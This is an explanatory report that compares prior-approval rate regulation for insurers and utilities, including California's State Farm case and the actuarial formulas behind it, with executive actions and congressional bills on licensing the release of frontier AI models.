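# Lessons from insurance and utility rate regulation for licensing frontier AI releases

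## What is prior approval, and why compare it with AI licensing?

Prior approval is a rule under which a company may not charge a new price until a regulator has approved it. It applies to electric and gas utilities across most of the United States, and to home and car insurers in a minority of states. The price per unit of insurance cover or electricity is called a rate. To change its rate, a company sends the regulator a filing, an application with the data and calculations behind the proposed rate, and must show that the rate is justified. Some people who worry about the most capable AI models want a similar rule for them, with a government deciding whether a developer may release a new model. Regulators have required prior approval of rates since the early twentieth century, so there is a long record of how companies behave under it.

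### One filing, from submission to decision

On 27 June 2024 State Farm General, California's largest home insurer, asked the state for permission to raise its homeowners rates by 30% overall. Most of the following dates come from the settlement that later ended the case, the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Request for Proposed Decision and Order re Rate Application* (2026). The department, which is led by an elected commissioner, notified the public of the request on 5 July. Three weeks later Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, petitioned to join the case as an intervenor, an outside party with a legal right to contest a filing. The commissioner admitted the group in August. In September State Farm waived the legal deadlines for a decision.

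In January 2025 fires destroyed large parts of Los Angeles. On 3 February State Farm asked for a 22% interim rate increase, with refunds if the final decision came out lower. The California Department of Insurance agreed an interim rate with the company within four days. Consumer Watchdog objected, and the commissioner, who makes the final decision, sent the request to an administrative law judge for a three-day hearing. In May he allowed a 17% increase, on condition that State Farm's parent company put in $400 million at once (California Department of Insurance, 2025).

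The full hearing, which the judge expected to last up to four weeks, never took place. The parties spent months on preliminary disputes, and much of the most laborious argument was over which of State Farm's materials the public, or the other side, could see. They settled in March 2026 at 17%. The commissioner signed the California Department of Insurance's *Order Adopting Proposed Decision Approving Stipulation, Additional Agreement and Order* (2026) on 23 July 2026, nearly 25 months after the filing. The interim rise for landlords' policies was 38% and the final rise was 32.8%, so State Farm owes those customers the difference with 10% interest. It must file again for all these policies by June 2027.

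The legal test throughout was whether the rate was "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", meaning too high, too low for the insurer to remain able to pay claims, or unequal between customers who pose the same risk. Regulators have formulas for calculating a rate from this test, but the parties negotiated this one. Neither the department nor Consumer Watchdog endorsed the methods in State Farm's filing. The judge reviewed the settlement and found that 17% met the legal test and fell within the range the actuarial evidence supported.

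### Stricter and looser systems

California's system is at the strict end of a range. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, charts every state's rules in *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025). The systems run from strictest to loosest as follows.

| System | When the insurer may use a new rate | Example |
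|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Once the regulator approves it, or a deadline passes without a decision | California, home and car insurance |
| Flex band | Without approval if the change stays within a set percentage | Alabama, most commercial insurance: only rises of 10% or more need approval |
| File-and-use | After filing it, sometimes after a waiting period; the regulator may reject it later | Texas, home and car insurance |
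| Use-and-file | At once, with the filing to follow | Illinois, home insurance: within 10 days |
| No filing | At once; the insurer keeps records in case the regulator asks | Kansas, large commercial customers |

The term "open competition" usually refers to the less restrictive systems, but its use is inconsistent. *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, applies it to California's system before 1988, when insurers only had to submit their rate manuals. The NAIC chart uses it for Colorado, where insurers must file 30 days in advance.

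The chart gives no totals, but its entries, which the NAIC last reviewed in August 2025, clearly show prior approval for home insurance in eleven states: Alabama, California, Hawaii, Iowa, New Jersey, North Carolina, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington and West Virginia. Maryland and South Carolina have prior approval laws but a lighter rule for competitive markets, and New York's entry is ambiguous.

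Whether an insurer needs prior approval depends on the kind of insurance as well as the state. Florida, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin let home insurers use a rate without advance approval but require it for workers' compensation, which pays employees injured on the job. Several states exempt insurance for large commercial customers from rate filing, presumably because these buyers can protect their own interests. Texas goes further than prior approval for title insurance, which protects property buyers against defects in ownership, and has its insurance commissioner set the rates.

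Many prior approval laws contain a deemer clause, which treats a filing as approved if the regulator has not decided by a deadline. This is meant to stop regulators from blocking a rate by doing nothing. The deadline is 30 days in Pennsylvania, extendable by another 30, and 60 days in West Virginia.

California's version shows how much the exceptions matter. According to the California Senate's fact sheet on the state's rate law, *Proposition 103* (2023), a filing counts as approved 60 days after public notice unless the commissioner calls a hearing. The commissioner must call one if the proposed increase exceeds 7% and someone requests a hearing in time. These larger filings also have a second deadline, 180 days after the department receives them, again with exceptions for hearings and lawsuits. The clock starts only when the department accepts the filing as complete. State Farm's filing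 was unlikely to win approval by default, because the company had requested a 30% increase and Consumer Watchdog had petitioned for a hearing. The company therefore gave up little when it waived the deadlines.

### Why states control these prices

The case for regulating utilities starts from natural monopoly, which the legal scholar Richard Posner defined in 1969 as a market in which one firm can meet the whole demand more cheaply than two or more. Running two sets of power lines down every street costs more than running one, so a single company tends to end up serving each street, and only regulation then stops it from overcharging. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over gas and electric rates, and most other states followed over the next decade or so.

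A commission sets those rates in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility files its costs and the revenue it wants. The commission's staff, consumer advocates and large customers question the figures and file their own evidence, and a hearing usually follows. The commission then sets the revenue the company may collect, enough to cover its reasonable running costs plus an allowed return, which is a percentage of the capital it has invested. *The Hidden Regulators*, by researchers at NYU's CSMaP, lists rulemaking, permitting, planning and advising alongside rate setting among commissions' powers over data centres, so AI companies already deal with them on some matters.

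Rate regulation in insurance needs another explanation, because most insurance markets have many sellers. Shearer (2026), in *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility*, traces the first rules to insurers that charged too little. New fire insurers would undercut the established ones, take their customers and then fail when a city burned. An 1835 fire in New York bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 insurers. The surviving companies kept trying to agree on higher prices, and the public came to resent that too. Kansas passed the first law giving a state official power over rates in 1909. Insurers sued and lost in *German Alliance Insurance Co. v. Lewis* (1914), where the Supreme Court likened insurance to a tax by which a community spreads its losses, and reasoned that an insurer's failure harms far more people than the two parties to a policy.

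The argument for regulating rates grew stronger as states made car insurance mandatory, which most had done by the mid-1970s, because drivers could no longer legally respond to a high price by going without. Unfair differences in rates between customers had been a grievance from the start. In 1910, the governor of Texas complained that small property owners paid higher rates than their richer neighbours.

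Insurance rate regulation became nearly universal after the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that federal antitrust law applied to insurers, who were used to setting rates together. In 1945 Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempted insurance from that law to the extent that states regulated it. At least 30 states passed a model rate law in 1947 alone, with the industry's encouragement. From the 1970s states began to loosen regulation, and by Shearer's account more than 30 settled on systems in which the commissioner may reject a rate but need not approve it. California instead tightened regulation in 1988, when its voters narrowly passed Proposition 103, which ordered a 20% cut in rates, made the commissioner an elected official and introduced both prior approval and the paid intervenor.

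People still disagree about whether prior approval makes sense. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz argues that insurers now share data without fixing prices and that competition can do the regulator's job. Shearer replies that natural monopoly was never the original reason for regulating rates, and that competition raises commissions and advertising as readily as it lowers prices. He wants commissioners to refuse more rate increases, so his history is partly advocacy.

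### From rates to model releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, like those behind the leading chat assistants and coding agents. Laws often identify such models by the computing power used to train them. A developer can release a model by letting customers use it through an app or online service while the model stays on the developer's own machines. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run a copy.

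A release licence is government permission that a developer must get before releasing a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes this from a licence to develop a model. It says one reason to have both is that thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before release. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier-AI laws, but these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

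Drug approval is the usual template for a release licence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe how the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to run trials, then uses the results to decide whether they may sell the drug. They say this is workable because the FDA regulates an identifiable molecule more than the firm that makes it, regulators mostly know which harms to look for, and trials can measure how often those harms occur. They argue that frontier AI fits this template poorly for several reasons, starting with the difficulty of defining the product.

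Rate regulation starts with a company's filing. A handful of large insurers, or a single utility, file with the same regulator for decades, and they know their own costs and customers far better than the regulator does. The standard is open to argument, and either a statutory deadline or the company's losses create time pressure. Most of this would hold for a release licence. A few developers would file repeatedly, each time for a successor to one of their earlier models, under some standard such as "acceptably safe", and competitors' launches would create the time pressure. Developers would probably also fight over confidential material, as State Farm did, since they guard the details of their models at least as closely.

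Insurance rate approval and drug approval differ in degree. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because their profits depend on the next approval. But a drug's approval depends largely on that drug's trials, whereas an insurer's filing covers much the same business as its last one, and the regulator can compare the old forecast with the claims that followed.

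The differences between a rate and a release are at least as large as the similarities. If a regulator allows too high a rate, the company can refund the excess, as State Farm must do for the landlords it insures. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or undo harm already done. An insurer also supports its proposed rate with years of claims data, while no such record exists for the harms that most worry advocates of AI licensing. Finally, rate regulators rule on the price of a service that people already use, whereas a licensing regulator would decide whether a new product reaches them at all.

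Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, comes closest to this comparison on the utility side. He counts insurance among the industries that American law has treated as utilities, and asks which parts of the AI industry warrant the same tools. But the goals he lists for utility law concern reliable service, fair dealing and wide access, not the safety of a new product. A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) also proposed using utility tools to remedy concentration in the AI industry.

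The Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on frontier regulation is relevant to the repeat-filer point because it argues for regulating the large companies that develop frontier models. It cites financial services and insurance as precedents, and argues that rules that select models by their characteristics may soon be out of date. ControlAI, an advocacy group, has proposed a licence with automatic approval for models substantially similar to ones already licensed. This resembles a flex band based on added capability instead of a percentage change in rates, though the group cites drug regulation, not insurance.

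In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines a different but similar-sounding question, whether AI developers would behave more safely if they had to satisfy an insurer before getting cover. There the insurer judges the developer, whereas in a rate filing the insurer is the applicant, as an AI developer would be under a release licence.

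## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model can be released?

As of December 2026, no US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so formally the developer decides. In practice, the federal government has also influenced the decision since June. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, then asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, and it has not published the rules it now follows. Several members of Congress want a statute to replace this arrangement. Their proposals differ on who could stop a release and how much they would have to prove first.

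### What the government did from June to August 2026

In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model. At the time, both companies chose their partners themselves.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other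 "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no review period for a release to the general public.

According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies (the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency) must consult. It does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

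Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable, the publicly available version of the same model. Commerce relied on export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable to the public.

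On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, and said the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes both statements. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part in the preview, whereas *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the risk-intelligence firm RANE, reports that the government vetted the first users. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

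In mid-July, citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had started to dictate which companies could get early access to new frontier models. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). So within about three months of Project Glasswing, the choice of partners had moved, at least in part, from AI developers to the White House.

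The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. It remained unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Because neither the test nor the framework is public, a developer has to ask the government whether the rules apply to its model.

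### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) supports that reading, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the stated aim as keeping American leadership in AI while dealing with risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

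Critics on the left and the right answer that a programme is not voluntary if the government can punish a company for staying out. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. In Conner's account, these steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The ban on Anthropic's models matters most to the argument because it showed other developers what might happen if they refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary preapproval system, and saw the Fable ban and the GPT-5.6 preview as confirmation.

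The law only partly supports the critics. As an article in Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory licence without a statute, and the order invokes none. A court would probably strike down an explicit permit requirement, which is why pressure would be informal. Export-control law already lets Commerce cut off a model's users, but Rozenshtein complains that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should use that power or by what standard.

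The evidence so far consists only of one forced withdrawal, one delayed launch and a document that few people have seen. OpenAI said that going along was the best way to reach a wider release, and it has not said that it feared being treated as Anthropic was. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But for GPT-5.6, OpenAI waited for a yes and then launched, which is how prior approval works from the company's side. Only the unpublished framework or the next few launches could show whether every covered model now needs a yes.

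If this informal process is a licence, it is unusual by the standards of rate regulation. Unlike State Farm in California, OpenAI had no published test to argue from and no written ruling to appeal, and nobody outside the government could contest the decision. Conner worries that a president could use that freedom, for example, to give one political party's committee early access and refuse the other, or to hold up one company's model while its competitor's goes ahead. OpenAI waited 12 days for a decision, compared with 25 months for State Farm.

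Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the order itself. It argues that, regardless of the disclaimer in section 3(c), any workable mandatory system would need a government test that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. However, the test covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would fall below the threshold.

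### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal regulation is milder. It would require every developer to let CAISI evaluate a frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

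The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its main objection is that the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity. With too few staff or tools, the agency would miss deadlines and models would be released unexamined. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from nothing. The think tank suggests that with only about five frontier developers to examine, government staff might do the work faster and more independently. It argues that the blueprint's real force comes from legal liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers, and considers this the hardest part to define. The emphasis on liability makes sense because, if nobody can stop a release, a bad evaluation matters mainly as evidence that could later show the developer knew of the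 danger.

Anthropic's June framework went further and would let the government block a deployment or reverse one that had already happened. The company's later draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress, was narrower. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

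The two Anthropic texts differ mostly in who has to act first. Under the June framework, the government could block a model and leave the company to object. Under the October bill, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block the model, which would stay available or go on sale in the meantime.

### What Congress is considering

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

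The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main added duties |
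|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

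The registration duty bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file. It differs from a licence because the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives Commerce no power to refuse it. The officials who run the system could raise the thresholds for the tiers by regulation but could not lower them.

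Commerce would issue real licences only to the verification organisations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test a developer's safety measures. A licensed organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. It would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation 7 more to give its opinion on it. The developer could release a model in the meantime, and an unfavourable opinion would not automatically affect a release. However, the organisation would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

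The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, which may stop a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and it normally follows notice and a chance for the developer to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. Even if both use all their time, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

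A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new finding each time based on the current facts. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

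*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as still a "visibility bill" at heart, with a large stick attached. That fairly summarizes the developer's daily experience, which would mostly be publishing and reporting. But the stick would also constrain the government. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, stresses that these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the president specifically. If Commerce repeated its action of 12 June on that ground, Anthropic could have a court declare it unenforceable. An administration could still try to avoid the clause by giving another reason for its order, such as espionage.

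The bill's other contested provision would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

A second bipartisan group, by contrast, would let states go further than federal law. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and include emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said developers should be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use, and that the bill would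 bring in outsiders to check it. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the legislative text, so it is too early to tell whether the bill would make this a condition of release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after a cyber incident involving two OpenAI models, deals with models after something has gone wrong. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a release licence. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on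 the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### State and European law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the longest record of the three state laws. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. No official approves the framework or the report. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

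New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act puts its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's insurers and reviews their rates. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill within a few weeks of the June executive order.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order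 them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Where each one sits on the ladder

The insurance systems differ mainly in whether the company has to wait for the regulator's answer. Most of the AI proposals would let a developer publish its documents and release the model on the same day, so they differ less on timing than on whether anyone can block the release.

| Regime or proposal | Who could stop a release | Closest insurance system |
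|---|---|---|
| June executive order, as written | No one | No filing |
| The same order, as applied to GPT-5.6 | The administration, before the broad launch | Prior approval, without a published standard or deadline |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release waits for government tests | Prior approval, if a model has to pass them |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government, before or after release | File-and-use, with a broad power to reject |
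| EU AI Act | The Commission, after release | File-and-use |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act outline | The government, in an emergency | File-and-use, with a narrow power to reject |
| Anthropic's October bill | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk | File-and-use, with the power to reject moved to a judge |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No one | File-and-use after a waiting period, with no power to reject |
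| State laws | No one | File-and-use, with no power to reject |

Some of these matches are loose. OpenAI's deadline resembles a deemer clause, but a deemer clause limits a regulator that could have refused, and CAISI could not refuse. The lapse of a FRONTIER Act order after 45 or 90 days is a closer match, since the Secretary could stop a model and would lose that power by failing to act. The same bill also has something like a flex band. Developers would have to publish a new report for a new model or a "substantial modification" of an old one, and Commerce would define by regulation which changes are too small to count as substantial.

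Nearly all of these designs differ from rate regulation in who bears the burden of proof. Under prior approval, the insurer must justify a new rate, and the old rate stays in force during review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model is available by default and the Secretary has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's October bill starts from the same default but requires the government to prove its case earlier, to a judge. Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the informal process that OpenAI went through in June start with the model off the market.

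## How does a regulator decide that a rate is justified?

Insurance and utility regulators both estimate what a service will cost to provide, plus a profit, and then check whether the proposed rate would bring in about that much. The calculation is simple, and companies, regulators and intervenors argue mostly about its inputs. A modest change in one input can turn a rate increase into a cut.

### Excessive, inadequate, unfairly discriminatory

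Most other states' laws use nearly the same words as the legal test in State Farm's case, which requires that a rate not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An inadequate rate is as unlawful as an excessive one, so a commissioner can break the law by holding rates down to please policyholders as well as by letting insurers charge whatever they like.

Unfair discrimination concerns how the insurer divides the total it charges among its customers, so a company can collect the right amount overall and still fail the test. Avoiding it can conflict with keeping insurance affordable. If an insurer charges every home its full expected cost, some owners cannot afford cover, but if it holds down prices in places prone to wildfire, customers elsewhere pay the difference.

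In its 2026 settlement, State Farm agreed to keep until the end of 2026 some policies it had planned to drop, including those of customers with claims from the Los Angeles fires. It could still drop the rest. Under the settlement text filed with the California Department of Insurance, the promise to customers with fire claims was void unless the commissioner found that treating them differently was not in itself unfair discrimination.

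Actuaries, who estimate insurance costs, try to use one number to judge whether a rate is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), a rate passes all three tests if it is a sound estimate of the expected future cost of covering that customer. The society withdrew the statement in 2020 and reinstated it in 2021 as a reference for US-regulated rates. The principle settles a case only when the parties agree on the estimate, and the statement allows for "informed actuarial judgments".

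California's regulations narrow that room by giving formulas for the maximum and minimum permitted premiums. An insurer can ask for a variance, an exception that changes the formula's result. State Farm's 2024 request for a 30% increase depended on a variance meant to protect an insurer's solvency. Without it, the standard formula called for a 9.2% cut by the company's own calculation, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Request for Hearing* (2024). Consumer Watchdog thought the cut should be much larger, and pointed out that State Farm's parent company held a surplus of $134 billion. The 17% settlement used the same variance, so the gap between the formula's result and the final rate came largely from a judgment about the company's finances.

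### The insurance formula

The main input is the loss ratio, the share of each premium dollar that goes to claims and the cost of handling them. *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard actuarial textbook (Werner and Modlin, 2016), gives the example of a car insurer that covers 150,000 cars for a year, receives 7,500 claims and expects to pay $18.75 million on them. If customers paid $32 million in premiums, the loss ratio is 58.6%.

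An insurer's premiums must cover its losses, its expenses and its profit. Some expenses, such as rent, stay the same when the premium rises. Others, such as agents' commissions and premium taxes, rise with it, and so does a profit allowance that the insurer sets as a percentage of premium. Rearranging the equation gives the indicated change, the percentage by which the current rate should move:

indicated change = (loss ratio + fixed expense ratio) / (1 − variable expense ratio − profit allowance) − 1

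Suppose an insurer expects a loss ratio of 0.72 at its current rates, with fixed expenses of 0.08, variable expenses of 0.22 and a profit allowance of 0.05. The numerator is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, and the denominator is 1 − 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.73. Dividing gives 1.096, so the formula indicates a rate increase of about 9.6%.

The four inputs add up to 1.07, so the insurer is 7 cents short on each dollar of premium. It needs more than a 7% increase because commissions, taxes and profit also take 27 cents of every extra dollar. A customer who paid $100 would now pay $109.59, with $24.11 going to variable expenses, $5.48 to profit, and the remaining $80 covering the needed claims and fixed costs.

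### How the inputs move the answer

The loss ratio in the formula is a forecast that actuaries make by adjusting past claims. The table shows how much the adjustments matter by changing one input at a time. It assumes that 0.60 of the 0.72 comes from ordinary claims and 0.12 from an allowance for catastrophes. The trend and development figures are the ones State Farm and Consumer Watchdog disagreed on in 2025.

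| What changes | Loss ratio | Profit allowance | Indicated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 5% | +9.6% |
| Trend of 3.8% a year instead of 8.1%, over 30 months | 0.66 | 5% | +1.7% |
| Development factor of 1.725 instead of 1.793 | 0.70 | 5% | +6.5% |
| Catastrophe allowance doubles | 0.84 | 5% | +26.0% |
| Investment income lets the insurer accept less profit on premiums | 0.72 | 1% | +3.9% |

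Trend is the yearly growth in losses, here measured relative to premiums. It matters because the new rate will apply to claims that happen well after the ones in the data, 30 months later in Werner and Modlin's example. California lets insurers measure trend over the latest 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 quarters, and the insurer must show that its choice is the soundest. For homeowners, State Farm used 8 quarters and got 8.1%. Consumer Watchdog's actuary used figures that matched the 20-quarter result, 3.8%. According to the *Declaration of Nancy P. Watkins* (2025), written by an actuary whom State Farm hired, the available results ranged from −0.2% to +22.3%.

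Watkins noticed that Consumer Watchdog's actuary had chosen different periods for different kinds of policy, and that each choice gave the lowest result that was not negative. But State Farm also mixed its periods, using 8 quarters for homeowners and 20 for everything else, because it wanted to balance responsiveness to recent changes against stability. Werner and Modlin's textbook describes the choice in the same terms and leaves it to the actuary's judgment, so it could not have settled the argument.

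Loss development adjusts for claims that the insurer has not finished paying. The regulation leaves less choice here, because the insurer must average the three most recent years. Watkins objected that Consumer Watchdog's lower factor did not appear to come from such an average, and that its actuary had not explained it. A judge can decide this dispute much more easily than the one about trend.

Catastrophes cause the largest swings, so actuaries replace actual catastrophe losses with a long-run average to keep rates from jumping after a bad year and falling after a quiet one. California requires at least 20 years of data for home insurance. In 2024 State Farm used 34 years and gave recent years more weight. In February 2025 it shortened the period to 20 years and added the January fires. Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that this gave too much weight to 2025 and that the company had updated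 its catastrophe data without updating the rest. Watkins answered that wildfire risk had grown and that an earlier ruling in another State Farm case had endorsed giving recent years extra weight. The commissioner said at a meeting that the catastrophe allowance had doubled between June 2024 and February 2025 (transcript of the California Department of Insurance's *Follow up Meeting re State Farm General Insurance Company Request*, 2025).

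Insurers use computer simulations called catastrophe models to estimate losses from disasters too rare for an average to capture. California changed its rules in December 2024 to let home insurers use them for wildfire. Consumer Watchdog calls the models black boxes because outsiders cannot easily check them. Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, counts ten home insurers that have sought a total of $571 million in increases under the new rules. That figure covers their full requests, so some of it may reflect ordinary growth in costs instead of the models.

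The more an insurer earns by investing premiums before it pays claims, the less profit it needs from the premiums themselves. In December 2014 State Farm General applied for a rate increase, which it later set at 6.4%. It assumed a 2.40% yield on its own investments, which were all bonds. The commissioner calculated a 5.84% yield from the accounts of the whole State Farm group, which held a good deal of stock, and ordered a 7% rate cut. The California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *State Farm General Ins. Co. v. Lara* (2021) because the statute refers to "the insurance company's investment income", and the company was State Farm General, not the group. The order also settled other disputed points, so the yield may not explain the whole gap of more than 13 points between the requested increase and the cut. State Farm General's previous filing had used a 4.94% yield on $128.8 billion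 of assets, though the company itself held only $5.7 billion.

### The utility formula

Utility rates must usually be "just and reasonable". A commission first sets the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect in a year. The formula below follows a 2012 history that Karl McDermott wrote for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade body for investor-owned utilities. TransAlta (2014), a power company, submitted the history in an Ontario case.

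revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × rate base

The rate base is the capital that investors have put into power plants, lines and other equipment, minus the part that customers have already paid back through depreciation charges. Suppose a utility has operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million, taxes of $50 million and a rate base of $2,000 million, on which the commission allows a 7.5% return. The return is $150 million, so the revenue requirement is $700 million. If the utility sells 7 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents.

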